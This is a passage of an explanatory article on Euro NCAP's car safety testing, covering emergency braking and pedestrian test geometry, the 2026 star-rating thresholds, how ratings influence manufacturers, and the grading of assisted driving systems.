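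By comparison, a car that brakes itself at 9 m/s² from 80 km/h needs only 27.4 metres to stop and can start braking as late as 1.2 seconds before impact. Euro NCAP lets the manufacturer choose automatic braking instead of a warning for these runs. There is a good case for choosing it, because an alarm that sounded four seconds before the car reached any stationary vehicle would often go off when the driver had seen the queue and was about to slow down.

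### Why pedestrians are harder

Unlike a stationary car, a crossing pedestrian starts the test outside the tested car's path, even when nothing blocks the view. In Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), an adult walking from the near side starts 4.0 metres from the point of impact with the middle of the car. The dummy reaches 5 km/h over the first metre and covers the remaining three at that speed in 2.2 seconds. An adult running from the far side starts 6.0 metres away and reaches 8 km/h after 1.5 metres.

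A car that is 1.8 metres wide and travelling at 50 km/h, with brakes that take half a second to reach full force, has to start braking about a second before it would hit the pedestrian. At that moment, the walking adult is still half a metre outside the car's path and the running adult is about 1.4 metres outside it, so the system has to predict that they will keep going.

On public roads, many people walk briskly up to the kerb and stop. A system that brakes early enough to pass the test may also brake for some of them. Because every scenario leads to a collision without intervention, the tests reward early braking but do not measure how often the car brakes unnecessarily. To address this, Euro NCAP requires manufacturers to submit evidence that false alarms are rare if, in certain tests, a car travelling at 40 km/h or more slows by over 35 km/h. Euro NCAP may then run scenarios in which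 the car should not react.

In the hidden-child test, the car passes one metre from a row of parked cars, and the child walks out at 5 km/h, one metre beyond the front of the last one. If the tested car is 1.8 metres wide, its middle is 1.9 metres from the side of the parked cars, and the child covers that distance in 1.37 seconds. The one-metre gap between the child's path and the last parked car lets a sensor in the middle of the front bumper see slightly round the corner. This adds the time the car takes to travel one metre, or 0.09 seconds at 40 km/h, so the child is visible for about 1.46 seconds before impact.

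The table compares this with the moment when the car must start braking to stop in time, again with brakes that take half a second to reach 9 m/s²:

| Car's speed | Child comes into view | Braking must begin | Time left to recognise the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.55 s before impact | 0.54 s before impact | 1.01 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.49 s | 0.70 s | 0.79 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.46 s | 0.86 s | 0.60 s |
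| 50 km/h | 1.44 s | 1.01 s | 0.43 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.43 s | 1.17 s | 0.26 s |

The child is visible for almost the same time at every speed, because the child's walking pace determines most of that time. Braking takes more of it at higher speeds. At 60 km/h the system has about a quarter of a second to detect something small at the edge of a parked car, classify it as a person and start braking.

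These estimates are for an impact with the middle of the car and treat the child as a single point at the hip, whereas a system may need to see more of the body to recognise a person. But a car that slows down arrives later, and the child may have walked clear by then. Moving the sensor back to the windscreen, where most cars have their camera, changes the viewing time by only about a hundredth of a second.

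At 40 km/h the AsPeCSS model still hit the child, because it reacted only once the child was in the car's path. A system that acts soon after the child appears can avoid the same crash, so performance in this test depends more on quick recognition and prediction than on strong brakes.

### What the standard conditions exclude

All of this takes place on a clear, dry track. Each restriction removes something that could make two runs of the same car come out differently:

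| Excluded | Rule | What repeatability gains |
|---|---|---|
| Wet surface | No visible moisture; friction coefficient of at least 0.9 | Grip does not vary with the depth of water, so stopping distances are comparable |
| Rain and fog | No rain or snow falling; visibility above 1 km | Drops and mist, which change from minute to minute, do not weaken the sensors' signals |
| Cold | Air temperature above 5°C and below 40°C | There is no frost on the track, and the grip of the tyres varies less |
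| Low sun | No driving towards or away from direct sun; at least 2,000 lux and no strong shadows | The camera gets a similar picture in the morning and the afternoon |
| Clutter | No objects that could disturb the sensors within 5 metres of the car's path or 20 metres beyond its final position; plain background; no bridges or signs overhead | Stray reflections do not affect the result, and the target is the only thing to brake for |
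| Worn tyres | New tyres of the original make and size, run in before the test | Differences in stopping distance do not come from differences in tread |

Wind must also stay below 10 metres per second, because it can push a light target about.

These rules have changed little. Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2015), which covered the first pedestrian tests, already had the same limits for temperature, visibility, wind and daylight. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), an international test method for car-to-car emergency braking, also specifies the track, weather, surroundings and tyre condition.

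The restrictions make comparisons between cars fairer, but some of them also make the task much easier. Suppose a wet road allows braking at only 6 m/s² instead of 9. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking 0.77 seconds before it would reach the target can just stop on the dry track, but on the wet road it would hit at 29 km/h. To stop there, it would have to start braking 1.16 seconds before. The dry test cannot show whether the system would allow for the lower grip. Worn tyres would reduce grip further, since tread matters most on a wet road.

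Software that brakes for almost any strong radar echo can work on an empty track, but it would brake constantly on a street cluttered with signs, railings and parked cars. Euro NCAP's robustness layers now give some credit for performance in clutter, rain and low sun, but they are additions to the standard test.

Darkness is the only such condition in the standard programme. Laboratories repeat the pedestrian tests at night, except those in which the car is turning. The night tests matter because most of the pedestrian deaths in the British police data happened in darkness. The standard scenarios with cyclists, motorcycles and other cars take place only in daylight.

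Laboratories control lighting as carefully in night tests as in daytime tests. When the pedestrian crosses the road, the car uses dipped headlights under street lamps, and Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) refers to the European standard for road lighting. When the pedestrian walks along the road, there are no street lamps, and the car uses high beam if automatic high beam is standard equipment and dipped headlights otherwise.

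Driving Vision News, a trade publication on vehicle lighting, argues that street lamps make the pedestrian fairly easy for a camera to detect, so dipped headlight quality is not crucial. It makes a similar argument about the unlit test, where a normal high beam reaches about 150 metres and a car at 60 km/h takes almost ten seconds to close that distance on someone walking ahead of it. Detection is harder on an unlit road with only dipped headlights, which gives manufacturers a reason to fit automatic high beam to every version of a model.

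## How star ratings put pressure on manufacturers

Star ratings influence decisions such as whether a manufacturer makes automatic high beam standard or keeps selling it as an extra. The pressure reaches the manufacturer through several steps, beginning with a published plan and ending with a customer in a showroom. The early steps are much better documented than the later ones.

### From a roadmap to a showroom

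Manufacturers choose a car's sensors and electronics years before it goes on sale, so they need to know early what will earn points. They learned the outline of the 2026 scheme from Euro NCAP's *Vision 2030* in November 2022. Euro NCAP's board approved the points and thresholds in December 2023, according to *Rating Review 2023* (2023). The thresholds are the same in the *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), the version in force since July 2026. Manufacturers therefore had two years' notice of the first thresholds and four years' notice of the strictest ones, which apply from 2028.

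Manufacturers can weigh the points a technology earns against its cost. Speed assistance is worth up to 20 points in the 2026 scheme. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, is worth up to 15.

Equipment generally has to be standard to earn these points, so a manufacturer cannot submit a fully equipped car for testing and sell most buyers a version without the equipment. An item does not count as standard if buyers in any country can have it deleted from their order. Any subscription must be free for as long as the rating is valid, and for at least six years on any car registered in that time.

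A manufacturer that expects three or four stars can ask for a second rating of the same car with an optional Safety Pack. It must offer the pack on every version in every country, separately from other options, and commit to fitting it to an average of at least half of the cars sold while the rating is valid. If it misses that average, Euro NCAP bars it from future second ratings. Advertisements must also show the standard car's stars, except in countries where the pack is standard.

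Optional equipment can lower a rating too. If a car offers assisted driving, even as an extra, and the system does too little to keep the driver engaged, the car earns none of the 30 points for driver engagement.

The remaining steps depend on people outside the industry. Buyers see the stars in advertising. Škoda (2025) tells them that every model it has newly developed since 2008 has earned five, which would make a new four-star model awkward to launch. According to EV Powered, Lothar Schupet, who runs Zeekr in Europe, said customers now expect five stars. Journalists add to the pressure. After the Nissan Leaf received four stars in November 2026, Strubreiter (2026) wrote in *SUV im Crashtest* that manufacturers with fewer than five have to explain why.

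Company fleets can strengthen the effect of star ratings. If a company lets its employees choose only five-star cars, a model that falls one star short is unavailable to all of them. Insurers benefit from fewer claims and can pass some of the saving on as lower premiums, which gives buyers another reason to look at safety equipment.

### How points become stars

Each of the four stages has 100 points, and a car needs a minimum in every one.

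| Stage | Where the points are | Five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Occupant monitoring 30, driver engagement 30, vehicle assistance 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | Frontal collisions 60, lane departure 20, low-speed collisions 20 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | Frontal impact 40, side impact 35, rear impact 5, pedestrians and cyclists 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
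| Post-Crash Safety | Rescue information 40, automatic emergency call and braking after a crash 25, getting people out 35 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The required score in every stage drops by 10 points for each star below five, so a car needs 50, 60, 70 and 70 points in the four stages to earn four stars in 2026. Euro NCAP also weights the stages, with Crash Protection making up half of the total, but it uses the weights only to choose the best car in each class at the end of the year.

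A car that falls just short in one stage can use up to five spare points from a neighbouring stage. Points from Crash Avoidance can go to Safe Driving or Crash Protection, or five can be divided between them. Points cannot move between Safe Driving and Crash Protection, or into or out of Post-Crash Safety. Euro NCAP says it allows these transfers because neighbouring stages partly deal with the same crashes, and because some flexibility makes the rating less sensitive to tiny differences. The rating would otherwise be quite sensitive to them, since Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so 79.879 becomes 79.

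Other rules stop manufacturers from making up for a serious weakness with points earned elsewhere. A car cannot get five stars if the dummy measurements for any part of the body are red, the worst grade, in the main crash tests. It must also earn at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting the pedestrians and cyclists it hits before it can score for avoiding them in the frontal collision tests. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on AEB and leave the front of the car hard. Euro NCAP can also withhold a rating if a car's false alarms or abrupt steering corrections are unacceptable on public roads.

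### An invented car with one system missing

Suppose Euro NCAP tests a family hatchback in 2026. It scores 72 in Crash Avoidance, 82 in Crash Protection and 88 in Post-Crash Safety, enough for five stars in all three. The manufacturer sells ACC and steering assistance together as an optional extra.

| Safe Driving item | Points available | ACC and steering optional | ACC and steering standard |
|---|---|---|---|
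| Occupant monitoring | 30 | 13 | 13 |
| Driver monitoring | 25 | 18 | 18 |
| Ease of using the main controls | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed assistance | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| ACC | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Steering assistance | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 51 | 67 |

If ACC and steering assistance are optional, the car has 51 points and needs 60 for five stars. Crash Avoidance is two points above its minimum and can lend both, which brings the total to 53. Crash Protection also has two spare points but cannot lend them because it is not an adjacent category. The car therefore gets four stars. It would still get four if nine out of ten customers ordered these systems, unless the manufacturer applied for a Safety Pack rating. Making both systems standard would add 16 points and raise the rating to five stars.

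If the optional system failed the requirement to keep the driver engaged, the car would also lose its 22 points for driver monitoring and controls. That would leave it with 29 points in Safe Driving and a two-star rating, and it would have to borrow a point to get the second star.

### The first results

The BMW iX3 and Zeekr 7GT were the first cars rated under the new scheme, in July 2026, and both earned five stars, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). Four more cars followed in September and ten in November. Of these 16 cars, 14 have five stars with standard equipment.

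Both exceptions lacked equipment that their manufacturers could have made standard. Euro NCAP (2026) gave the Cupra Raval, a small electric car, four stars with standard equipment and five with its Safety Pack, which improves its performance at junctions and low speeds. The standard car was four points below the five-star threshold for Crash Avoidance and two below the threshold for Safe Driving. Under the published rules, its 91 points for Crash Protection could have made up for the shortfall in Crash Avoidance but not the one in Safe Driving, so two more points in Safe Driving would have earned it five stars.

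Most of the points the Nissan Leaf lost were in Crash Avoidance. According to *Euro NCAP 2026* (Hesse, 2026), Euro NCAP criticised the lack of standard radar sensors at the front corners, which help a car detect traffic from the side. An airbag between the front seats was also optional. The Leaf scored 58 points in Crash Avoidance, below even the four-star minimum of 60, so it must have used two points from another stage to make up the difference.

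Applying the 2028 thresholds to the same scores shows how much the scheme has still to tighten:

| Car | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Stars in 2026 | Stars on 2028 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr 7GT | 79 | 89 | 93 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Mercedes-Benz GLE | 74 | 87 | 90 | 92 | 5 | 4 |
| Škoda Peaq | 65 | 78 | 94 | 92 | 5 | 4 |
| Cupra Raval with Safety Pack | 72 | 77 | 91 | 95 | 5 | 4 |
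| Kia Seltos | 67 | 71 | 84 | 90 | 5 | 3 |
| Cupra Raval, standard | 58 | 66 | 91 | 95 | 4 | 3 |
| Nissan Leaf | 59 | 58 | 78 | 85 | 4 | 2 |

Of the 16 cars, only the Zeekr would keep five stars in 2028. The GLE already meets the 2027 requirements but would miss five stars in 2028 by one point, even after borrowing the maximum number of points. Safe Driving is the weakest stage for most cars, so manufacturers that want five stars in 2028 will have to put most of their effort into it.

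### Whether ratings changed the cars

In 2012, a Euro NCAP survey found that AEB was unavailable, even as an option, on 79 percent of car models on sale in Europe. Euro NCAP began awarding points for it in 2014, and EU law has required it on every new car since July 2024. This timeline fits the claim that ratings spread the technology, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the change they caused.

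Falling sensor prices would have spread AEB to some extent even without star ratings. But manufacturers would probably have fitted it to expensive models first and offered it as an option on cheaper ones, since people who buy the cheapest version of a car compare prices most closely. The standard-fitment rule changes that decision. It also helps lower sensor prices, because a sensor fitted to every car in a model range sells in larger numbers and becomes cheaper to make.

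The expected law is harder to rule out as a cause of increased fitment. After the EU adopted the General Safety Regulation in 2019, manufacturers designing future cars had to plan for AEB regardless of ratings. The effect of ratings should therefore be clearest between 2014 and 2019, and later increases in fitment are poor evidence for it. But the law also followed the ratings to some degree. Euro NCAP says type approval had "caught up" with technologies the organisation had been promoting.

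Manufacturers made some dashboards safe mainly where the crash dummy's knees would hit. This is clearer, though unflattering, evidence that star ratings changed car design, because cheaper materials or an expected law would not have produced that pattern.

Safety Packs offer another way to separate the causes. Cupra sells the Raval with and without the pack at the same time, so sensor prices and the law are the same for both. The standard version shows what Cupra fits when it accepts four stars. To earn the fifth, it has to fit the pack to half of the cars it sells. If fewer buyers than that would have chosen the pack anyway, the rating puts the technology on additional cars. The case also shows a limit to the pressure, because the fifth star was not valuable enough for Cupra to make the equipment standard. Kia made a similar choice with its EV4 in 2025, when Euro NCAP gave it four stars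 as standard and five with a pack that added radars. Manufacturers have to report the fitment rates of their packs every year, but Euro NCAP treats the data as confidential.

Over the next few years, speed assistance may provide a test of whether ratings lead manufacturers to improve a system beyond what the law requires. New models must have speed assistance, but the law allows large differences in quality. On Euro NCAP's road drives, the system identified the speed limit correctly in 68 percent of cases in the Aion UT, 79 percent in the Zeekr 7GT, 86 percent in the BMW iX3 and 91 percent in the BMW X5. If the low figures rise while the legal requirement stays the same, the rating will be a plausible cause.

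### Whether stars sell cars

Aled Williams, Euro NCAP's programme director, says in a Euro NCAP statement that safety still has a significant influence on people choosing a car. Euro NCAP depends on that being true, but there is at least one counterexample, the Dacia Sandero, which received two stars in 2021 and was the best-selling car in Europe in 2024. It might have sold even better with five stars, but its sales show that a car can sell well despite a low rating if it is cheap enough.

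A convincing study of how ratings affect sales would compare a model's sales before and after its rating changed, while its price and competitors stayed the same. Those conditions are rare because a new rating usually comes with a new or redesigned car. Fleet purchases might be easier to study, since researchers could compare a company's orders before and after it began requiring five-star cars.

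Manufacturers' own spending is better evidence that they expect good ratings to be profitable. Many pay to have their own cars rated. New Chinese brands do so even though European buyers barely know them, and Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* presents this as a sign that brands increasingly see a rating as essential for competing in Europe. The number of Chinese cars Euro NCAP assesses has risen nearly tenfold since 2021, although part of that increase must reflect the growing number of Chinese models on sale.

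Very low ratings attract a lot of publicity, but their effect on the cars is hard to determine. In December 2017 the Fiat Punto became the first car to receive no stars. The same basic design had earned five in 2005, but the tests had since become harder, and the Punto scored nothing for driver assistance. Fiat stopped making it the following year, but the rating may not have been the reason, because the design was 12 years old and due for retirement. The Renault Zoe also went from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021. The car itself had become worse in one respect, because Renault had replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest.

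Suzuki's recent results in Australasia are more encouraging. ANCAP gave the Fronx one star and the Swift three, and then gave the new electric e Vitara four, according to CarExpert's *Audi, Cupra, Nissan and Suzuki safety ratings revealed*. But these are three different cars, and the electric model may have had better equipment regardless of the earlier ratings.

### Who pays for the fifth star

Cost is the most serious objection to this kind of pressure. Extra sensors and airbags raise the price of a car, and a rule that requires them on every version causes the largest percentage increase for the cheapest versions. Buyers who can no longer afford the new car may keep an old one without any of this equipment.

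Euro NCAP accepts part of this argument. It would have preferred Cupra to make everything standard, but says the optional pack keeps the Raval affordable. In 2023 it decided not to actively pursue extending its policy on second ratings, because longer notice of new requirements seemed to make such ratings less necessary. The 2026 rules still include second ratings.

In its defence, Euro NCAP recalls that many manufacturers also called its crash tests financially unviable at first, but later accepted them. That is a reason to be sceptical of such complaints, but it is little evidence of what a radar costs today. Burnett (2026) notes in *Three Chinese EVs score five stars in latest Euro NCAP test* that Chinese manufacturers now fit enough technology as standard to earn five stars and often charge less than their established rivals. A five-star car can evidently be sold at a low price, but the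 Chinese cars may be cheap for other reasons, in which case their prices don't show what the equipment costs.

Williams's better reply is that safer cars also protect other road users. A pedestrian benefits from a car's AEB but has no say in whether the buyer pays for it, so the amount buyers are willing to spend understates the equipment's value. Settling the dispute would require knowing how many people a higher price keeps in older cars and comparing the resulting injuries with those the equipment prevents.

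Some manufacturers accept fewer stars. In 2022, Euro NCAP expected that some would be unable to meet its 2023 requirements. A brand that competes mainly on price, such as Dacia, has less to lose from a poor rating than Škoda, so ratings put the least pressure on makers of the cheapest, least-equipped cars, and only legal requirements reliably affect those cars.

### What a single number hides

Euro NCAP concedes that years of added tests have made its scheme more complicated and that safety has become harder to "sell". Star ratings address this by summarising the results, but they leave out most of the detail, which few people see. *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, published by The Car Expert, notes that The Car Expert is one of only a few sites to publish the full scores as well as the stars.

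Even a stage score can hide a weak result. The iX3's 86 percent for Crash Protection includes only 64 percent for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and 17 percent for protecting their pelvis, as Autotouring points out. Euro NCAP sets a minimum for each stage so that a strong stage can't make up for a very weak one, but within a stage it adds the points together. The rule about red results may not catch the problem either, because for pedestrians and cyclists it applies only if every tested point for that part of the body is red.

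A different complaint is that manufacturers in effect influence the tests they are rated on. Euro NCAP set the thresholds using recent test results and predictions of what later cars would achieve, and it has sometimes softened requirements to make a technology easier to introduce. It has also deliberately kept five stars achievable. In one set of results from November 2025, near the end of the old scheme, Euro NCAP gave five stars to 18 of 23 cars, which doesn't help buyers much when choosing between them.

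The tests inevitably depend to some extent on existing technology. If every car fails a test, as happened with the first version of the hidden-child scenario, no manufacturer gains a commercial advantage from being slightly better. Euro NCAP describes its role as rewarding innovators and early adopters, which requires at least one manufacturer to have technology that others can adopt. The high share of five-star cars in 2026 is also partly due to low initial thresholds, and probably also arose because manufacturers who were ready had their cars tested first.

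More troubling, manufacturers know exactly how to reach the threshold. Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP told Auto Express that "there is a formula to get five stars". A rating can then lead every manufacturer to follow the formula without making their cars equally safe in situations it doesn't cover. Euro NCAP's response is to vary the scenarios from 2026.

### How long a rating lasts

Ratings also expire. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating is valid for the rest of the three-year period in which the car was tested and for the next two periods, so any car tested between 2026 and 2028 keeps its rating until the end of 2034. Every year, the manufacturer has to confirm that the hardware and software are unchanged or that any changes leave the results close enough to the original ones. If the manufacturer doesn't, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating.

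A car can lose stars when it is reassessed against newer requirements. The Nissan Qashqai dropped from five stars to four in Australasia after changes to its specification, according to The Beep's *ANCAP rates Suzuki e VITARA four stars, Audi Q3 earns five*. But an unchanged car can keep its stars while the requirements for newer cars rise. A model that earned five stars in 2026 with 60 points in Safe Driving could still have them in 2034, even though cars rated from 2028 onward need at least 80 points for five stars. A buyer could tell the difference only from the date of the rating.

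## Grading assisted driving

Emergency braking takes over for a second or two after the driver has failed to act, but assisted driving can steer and control speed for hours, which changes how the driver behaves. If the car needs no help for a hundred kilometres of motorway, the driver tends to stop watching for hazards. If roadworks then hide the lane markings, the car depends on someone who isn't watching. A system that needs a steering correction every minute is less likely to cause this problem, because the driver has to stay alert.

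People become worse at supervising an assisted driving system the more capable it appears, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*. Monitoring the driver can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. ETSC also cites a US investigation of two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Jennifer Homendy, head of the National Transportation Safety Board, concluded in March 2026 that such systems are primarily a convenience and not a safety improvement.

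A test that rewarded only how well a system drives would push manufacturers towards systems that drivers trust too much. Euro NCAP tries to prevent this by capping the credit for a system's driving ability at the credit the car earns for keeping its driver involved.

### How the grade is calculated

Laboratories give each car three scores out of 100 under the current version of Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (July 2026).

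| Score | Where the points are |
|---|---|
| Vehicle assistance | Speed assistance 25, adaptive cruise control 45, steering 30 |
| Driver engagement | Consumer information 25, display of the system's status 25, driver monitoring 25, response to the driver's steering 25 |
| Safety backup | Blocked sensors 25, sleeping or unresponsive drivers 25, collision avoidance 50 |

The lower of vehicle assistance and driver engagement becomes the score for "assistance competence". Adding safety backup gives a total out of 200:

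Total = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

A car needs 160 points for "Very Good", 140 for "Good", 120 for "Moderate" and 100 for "Entry".

Suppose a car scores 90 for vehicle assistance, 60 for driver engagement and 85 for safety backup. Its assistance competence is 60, the lower of the first two scores, and its total is 145, which is "Good". If the manufacturer raises vehicle assistance to 100 by improving the steering and cruise control, the total is still 145. If it raises driver engagement to 80 instead, the total becomes 165, which is "Very Good". Averaging vehicle assistance and driver engagement would have given the original car 75 + 85 = 160, enough for the top grade.

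The rule gives an unbalanced car no credit for the excess but does not penalise it. A car that scores 60 for both assistance and engagement gets the same total as one that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement, although by Euro NCAP's own reasoning the more capable car needs a more engaged driver. The rule also assumes that one point of engagement offsets one point of assistance, and the protocol contains no evidence for that ratio.

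### What the car can do

The cruise control tests use many of the same situations as the emergency braking tests, but the car has to respond earlier and more gently. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) counts only braking of up to 5 m/s². At the highest test speed, 130 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 130 metres to stop, compared with 72 metres at 9 m/s². It must therefore start braking 3.6 seconds before it would hit a stationary car.

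In a cut-in test, a soft target in the next lane moves in front of the tested car. In the faster version, the tested car travels at 120 km/h and the target at 70 km/h, and the target finishes its lane change at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds. To lose the 50 km/h difference before impact at 5 m/s², the car must start braking by a TTC of 1.4 seconds. If it waited until the target was fully in its lane, it would have about a tenth of a second to spare. The target takes around three seconds to change lanes, so a good system can start slowing down while the target is still moving across.

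In the slower version, the tested car travels at 50 km/h and the target at 10 km/h. Without braking, the car would reach the target just as the target finished changing lanes, so the system has to react while the target is only partly in the car's lane.

In a cut-out test, the tested car follows a large vehicle that hides a stationary car. The large vehicle changes lane without indicating, three seconds before it would hit the stationary car. At 70 km/h, that is 58 metres away. The stationary car is then directly ahead of the tested car.

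To test steering, the laboratory drives the car through an S-bend at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h. The car earns full points if it stays in its lane through both turns, and half points if it stays in its lane through the first turn and recovers after crossing a line in the second. Euro NCAP does not expect the car to stay centred in every corner.

Another test checks how the car restarts after following traffic to a standstill. The laboratory puts a pedestrian dummy between the car and the vehicle ahead, then drives that vehicle away. The tested car must stay still. In a separate run, the driver looks away, and the car must wait until the driver has looked back at the road for at least half a second. Cars that resume only after the driver confirms earn half the points.

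### Keeping the driver involved

The driver engagement assessment begins with what the manufacturer tells buyers. A system name that contains "assist" or a variation of it earns 10 points, while a neutral name earns five. Names that imply more automation than the car provides, such as those with "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive", earn no points. The protocol has no explicit rule for names that combine a rewarded word with a prohibited one, such as Volvo's Pilot Assist.

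Marketing is worth five points, and a single violation, such as a picture of a moving car whose driver isn't touching the wheel, loses all of them. Another five points depend on a handbook that explains the system's limits, and five more on a quick start guide, including two for a video that owners can play on the car's screen.

For full points, the car must also have an indicator in the driver's line of sight that always shows whether the car is controlling nothing, only its speed, or both speed and steering. The indicator uses green for the assisted mode. When assistance decreases, the car must add a sound or a vibration, since a driver who has stopped watching the road may not be watching the indicator either.

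Driver monitoring has 25 points. Five are for detecting reliably whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and a sensor that only measures turning force on the wheel does not qualify. The other 20 are mainly for systems that detect three kinds of distraction:

- A long distraction is a single long look away from the road.
- A short distraction is a series of quick glances that gradually reduce the driver's awareness.
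- Phone use is a form of short distraction in which the driver keeps looking at a mobile phone.

The system earns more points if it recognises different ways of looking away. Some drivers turn their head (an "owl" movement), while others move only their eyes (a "lizard" movement), which is harder for a camera to detect. For each combination, the car can earn points by warning the driver, intervening, or both. A car that gives every warning but never intervenes can earn 15 of the 20 points. It can earn four more by locking the driver out of assisted mode for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes.

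A car may wait longer before warning a distracted driver in assisted mode than in manual driving, for example 4.5 seconds instead of three. At 130 km/h, the car then travels 162 metres before the warning instead of 108. The manufacturer has to adapt the delay to the situation and use the normal timing in at least one setting where attention is critical, such as complex traffic. The longer delay is defensible because constant warnings annoy people and may make them look for ways to defeat the system. But the delay is longest when traffic is calm, which is also when attention is most likely to drift.

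The laboratory spot-checks these functions against the manufacturer's dossier. If something blocks the camera completely, the assisted mode must switch off within ten seconds.

The remaining 25 points depend on how the car reacts when the driver steers, for instance to avoid a pothole. In the pothole test, the car travels at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The laboratory turns the wheel one way and back over four seconds, so that the car comes within about 15 centimetres of the edge of the lane. It does this three times with steering assistance on and three times with it off, and compares the torque needed. The car earns all five points for steering force if the assisted steering needs no more than 2.5 newton metres, or at most a third more than without assistance. If assistance at least doubles the torque, the car earns none. In a second test, the car swerves half a metre over the line,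 and the worse of the two results counts.

A further 20 points depend on how the steering assistance behaves while the driver steers. It must keep helping throughout the pothole manoeuvre, yield when the driver changes lanes, and resume automatically afterwards. If the wheel resists or the system switches off whenever the driver steers, drivers may learn not to steer, which makes them less ready to take over.

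### When something fails

Safety backup covers situations in which the car or the driver no longer does what the other expects. Staff simulate a failed sensor by covering it with a blocking material, such as a radar absorber. They do this before the car starts, while the car is moving with the system off, and while the system is active. The system must stay off or switch itself off, and it must display a warning. Staff also cover half of each camera's view, because partial dirt is harder to detect than complete darkness.

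An active system has two minutes to switch off, which is generous because a car at 130 km/h covers more than four kilometres in that time. The fault is also realistic. According to ETSC, US authorities are investigating whether Tesla's system fails to warn drivers when its cameras are degraded.

One test for an unresponsive driver uses a straight road with at least two lanes. The test driver sets the car to 80 km/h in the second lane, lets it settle and releases the wheel. The car earns 10 points if it eventually detects that the driver is not responding and slows to a stop or a very low speed while still steering. It can earn up to five more by first moving to a slower lane or the emergency lane. The car can earn another 10 points for detecting sleep and microsleep if it warns the driver and increases its distance from the vehicle ahead.

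Half of the safety backup score comes from collision avoidance. The laboratory repeats many of the cruise control tests, but now the car may use its emergency systems and brake as hard as it can. Some tests are also harder. In the cut-out test, the large vehicle leaves the lane two seconds before it would reach the stationary car, instead of three. In the faster cut-in test, the time to collision is half a second instead of 1.5. Even full braking would then be too late, so the car has to react before the target finishes changing lanes.

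### Separate from the stars, with one link

Euro NCAP keeps these grades separate from the star rating because manufacturers typically sell assisted driving as an option. A model can therefore have five stars and a mediocre grade. For the grading test, staff choose a car with all the relevant options, including any that need a subscription.

To avoid the star-rating penalty for poor driver engagement, a car that offers assisted driving must earn at least half of the points for driver monitoring and at least half of those for its response to the driver's steering. If it misses either minimum, it gets no driver monitoring points in the star rating. The assisted driving protocol does not mention the five points for easy-to-use controls, so the loss may be up to 25 points rather than the 30 given earlier. The invented hatchback from the previous section would get two stars with either loss.

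The grade has no minimum score for driver monitoring. One would be useful, because a car with no driver monitoring at all can still score 75 for engagement. With 75 for vehicle assistance and 85 for safety backup, it would reach 160 and be graded "Very Good". In a similar case in June 2025, Euro NCAP (2025) graded the Kia EV3 "Very Good" although it earned only 5 of 20 points for driver monitoring. The car earned 23 points for consumer information and 74.6 for driver engagement overall. If it earned the same share of driver monitoring points under the 2026 rules, it would lose points in its star rating.

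### The results so far

Euro NCAP began evaluating assisted driving systems in 2018. In the first graded round, in 2020, the Mercedes GLE earned 174 of 200 points, the BMW 3 Series 172 and the Audi Q8 162, according to Carmudi's *Euro NCAP begins testing driver-assist technologies*. All three were rated "Very Good".

By its October 2024 round, Euro NCAP had extended its driver monitoring requirements and added motorcyclists to its safety backup assessment. Euro NCAP (2024) rated the BMW i5 and Mercedes C-Class "Very Good" and the Volkswagen ID.7 and Volvo EC40 "Good". When the driver did not respond, the Mercedes moved to the hard shoulder and stopped, while the BYD Atto 3 switched off its steering support but maintained its speed. The BYD also performed poorly against stationary vehicles, and Euro NCAP labelled it "Not Recommended".

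Euro NCAP graded nine more cars in June 2025. The table gives their scores from *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) and adds the totals.

| Car | Assistance competence | Safety backup | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85 | 92 | 177 | Very Good |
| Toyota bZ4X | 83 | 89 | 172 | Very Good |
| Renault 5 | 73 | 92 | 165 | Very Good |
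| Kia EV3 | 74 | 88 | 162 | Very Good |
| Xpeng G9 | 71 | 71 | 142 | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62 | 79 | 141 | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62 | 72 | 134 | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65 | 62 | 127 | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30 | 94 | 124 | Moderate |

The Renault 5 is relatively affordable, so a high grade does not require an expensive car. The Volvo lost points partly because drivers had to look at a central touchscreen to see its alerts. It also never locked drivers out of assisted driving, even after repeated warnings to put their hands back on the wheel.

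Tesla's result illustrates the balance rule most clearly. The Model S had the best safety backup of the nine cars but by far the lowest assistance competence. Euro NCAP objected to the name Autopilot and to promotional material that suggested full automation. The steering assistance also resisted the driver's input and switched off when overridden.

The objection to the name is the easiest to dismiss, since the name does not affect how the car drives. Under the 2026 points, a better name could add at most 10 to the car's score, and the resulting total of 134 would still be "Moderate".

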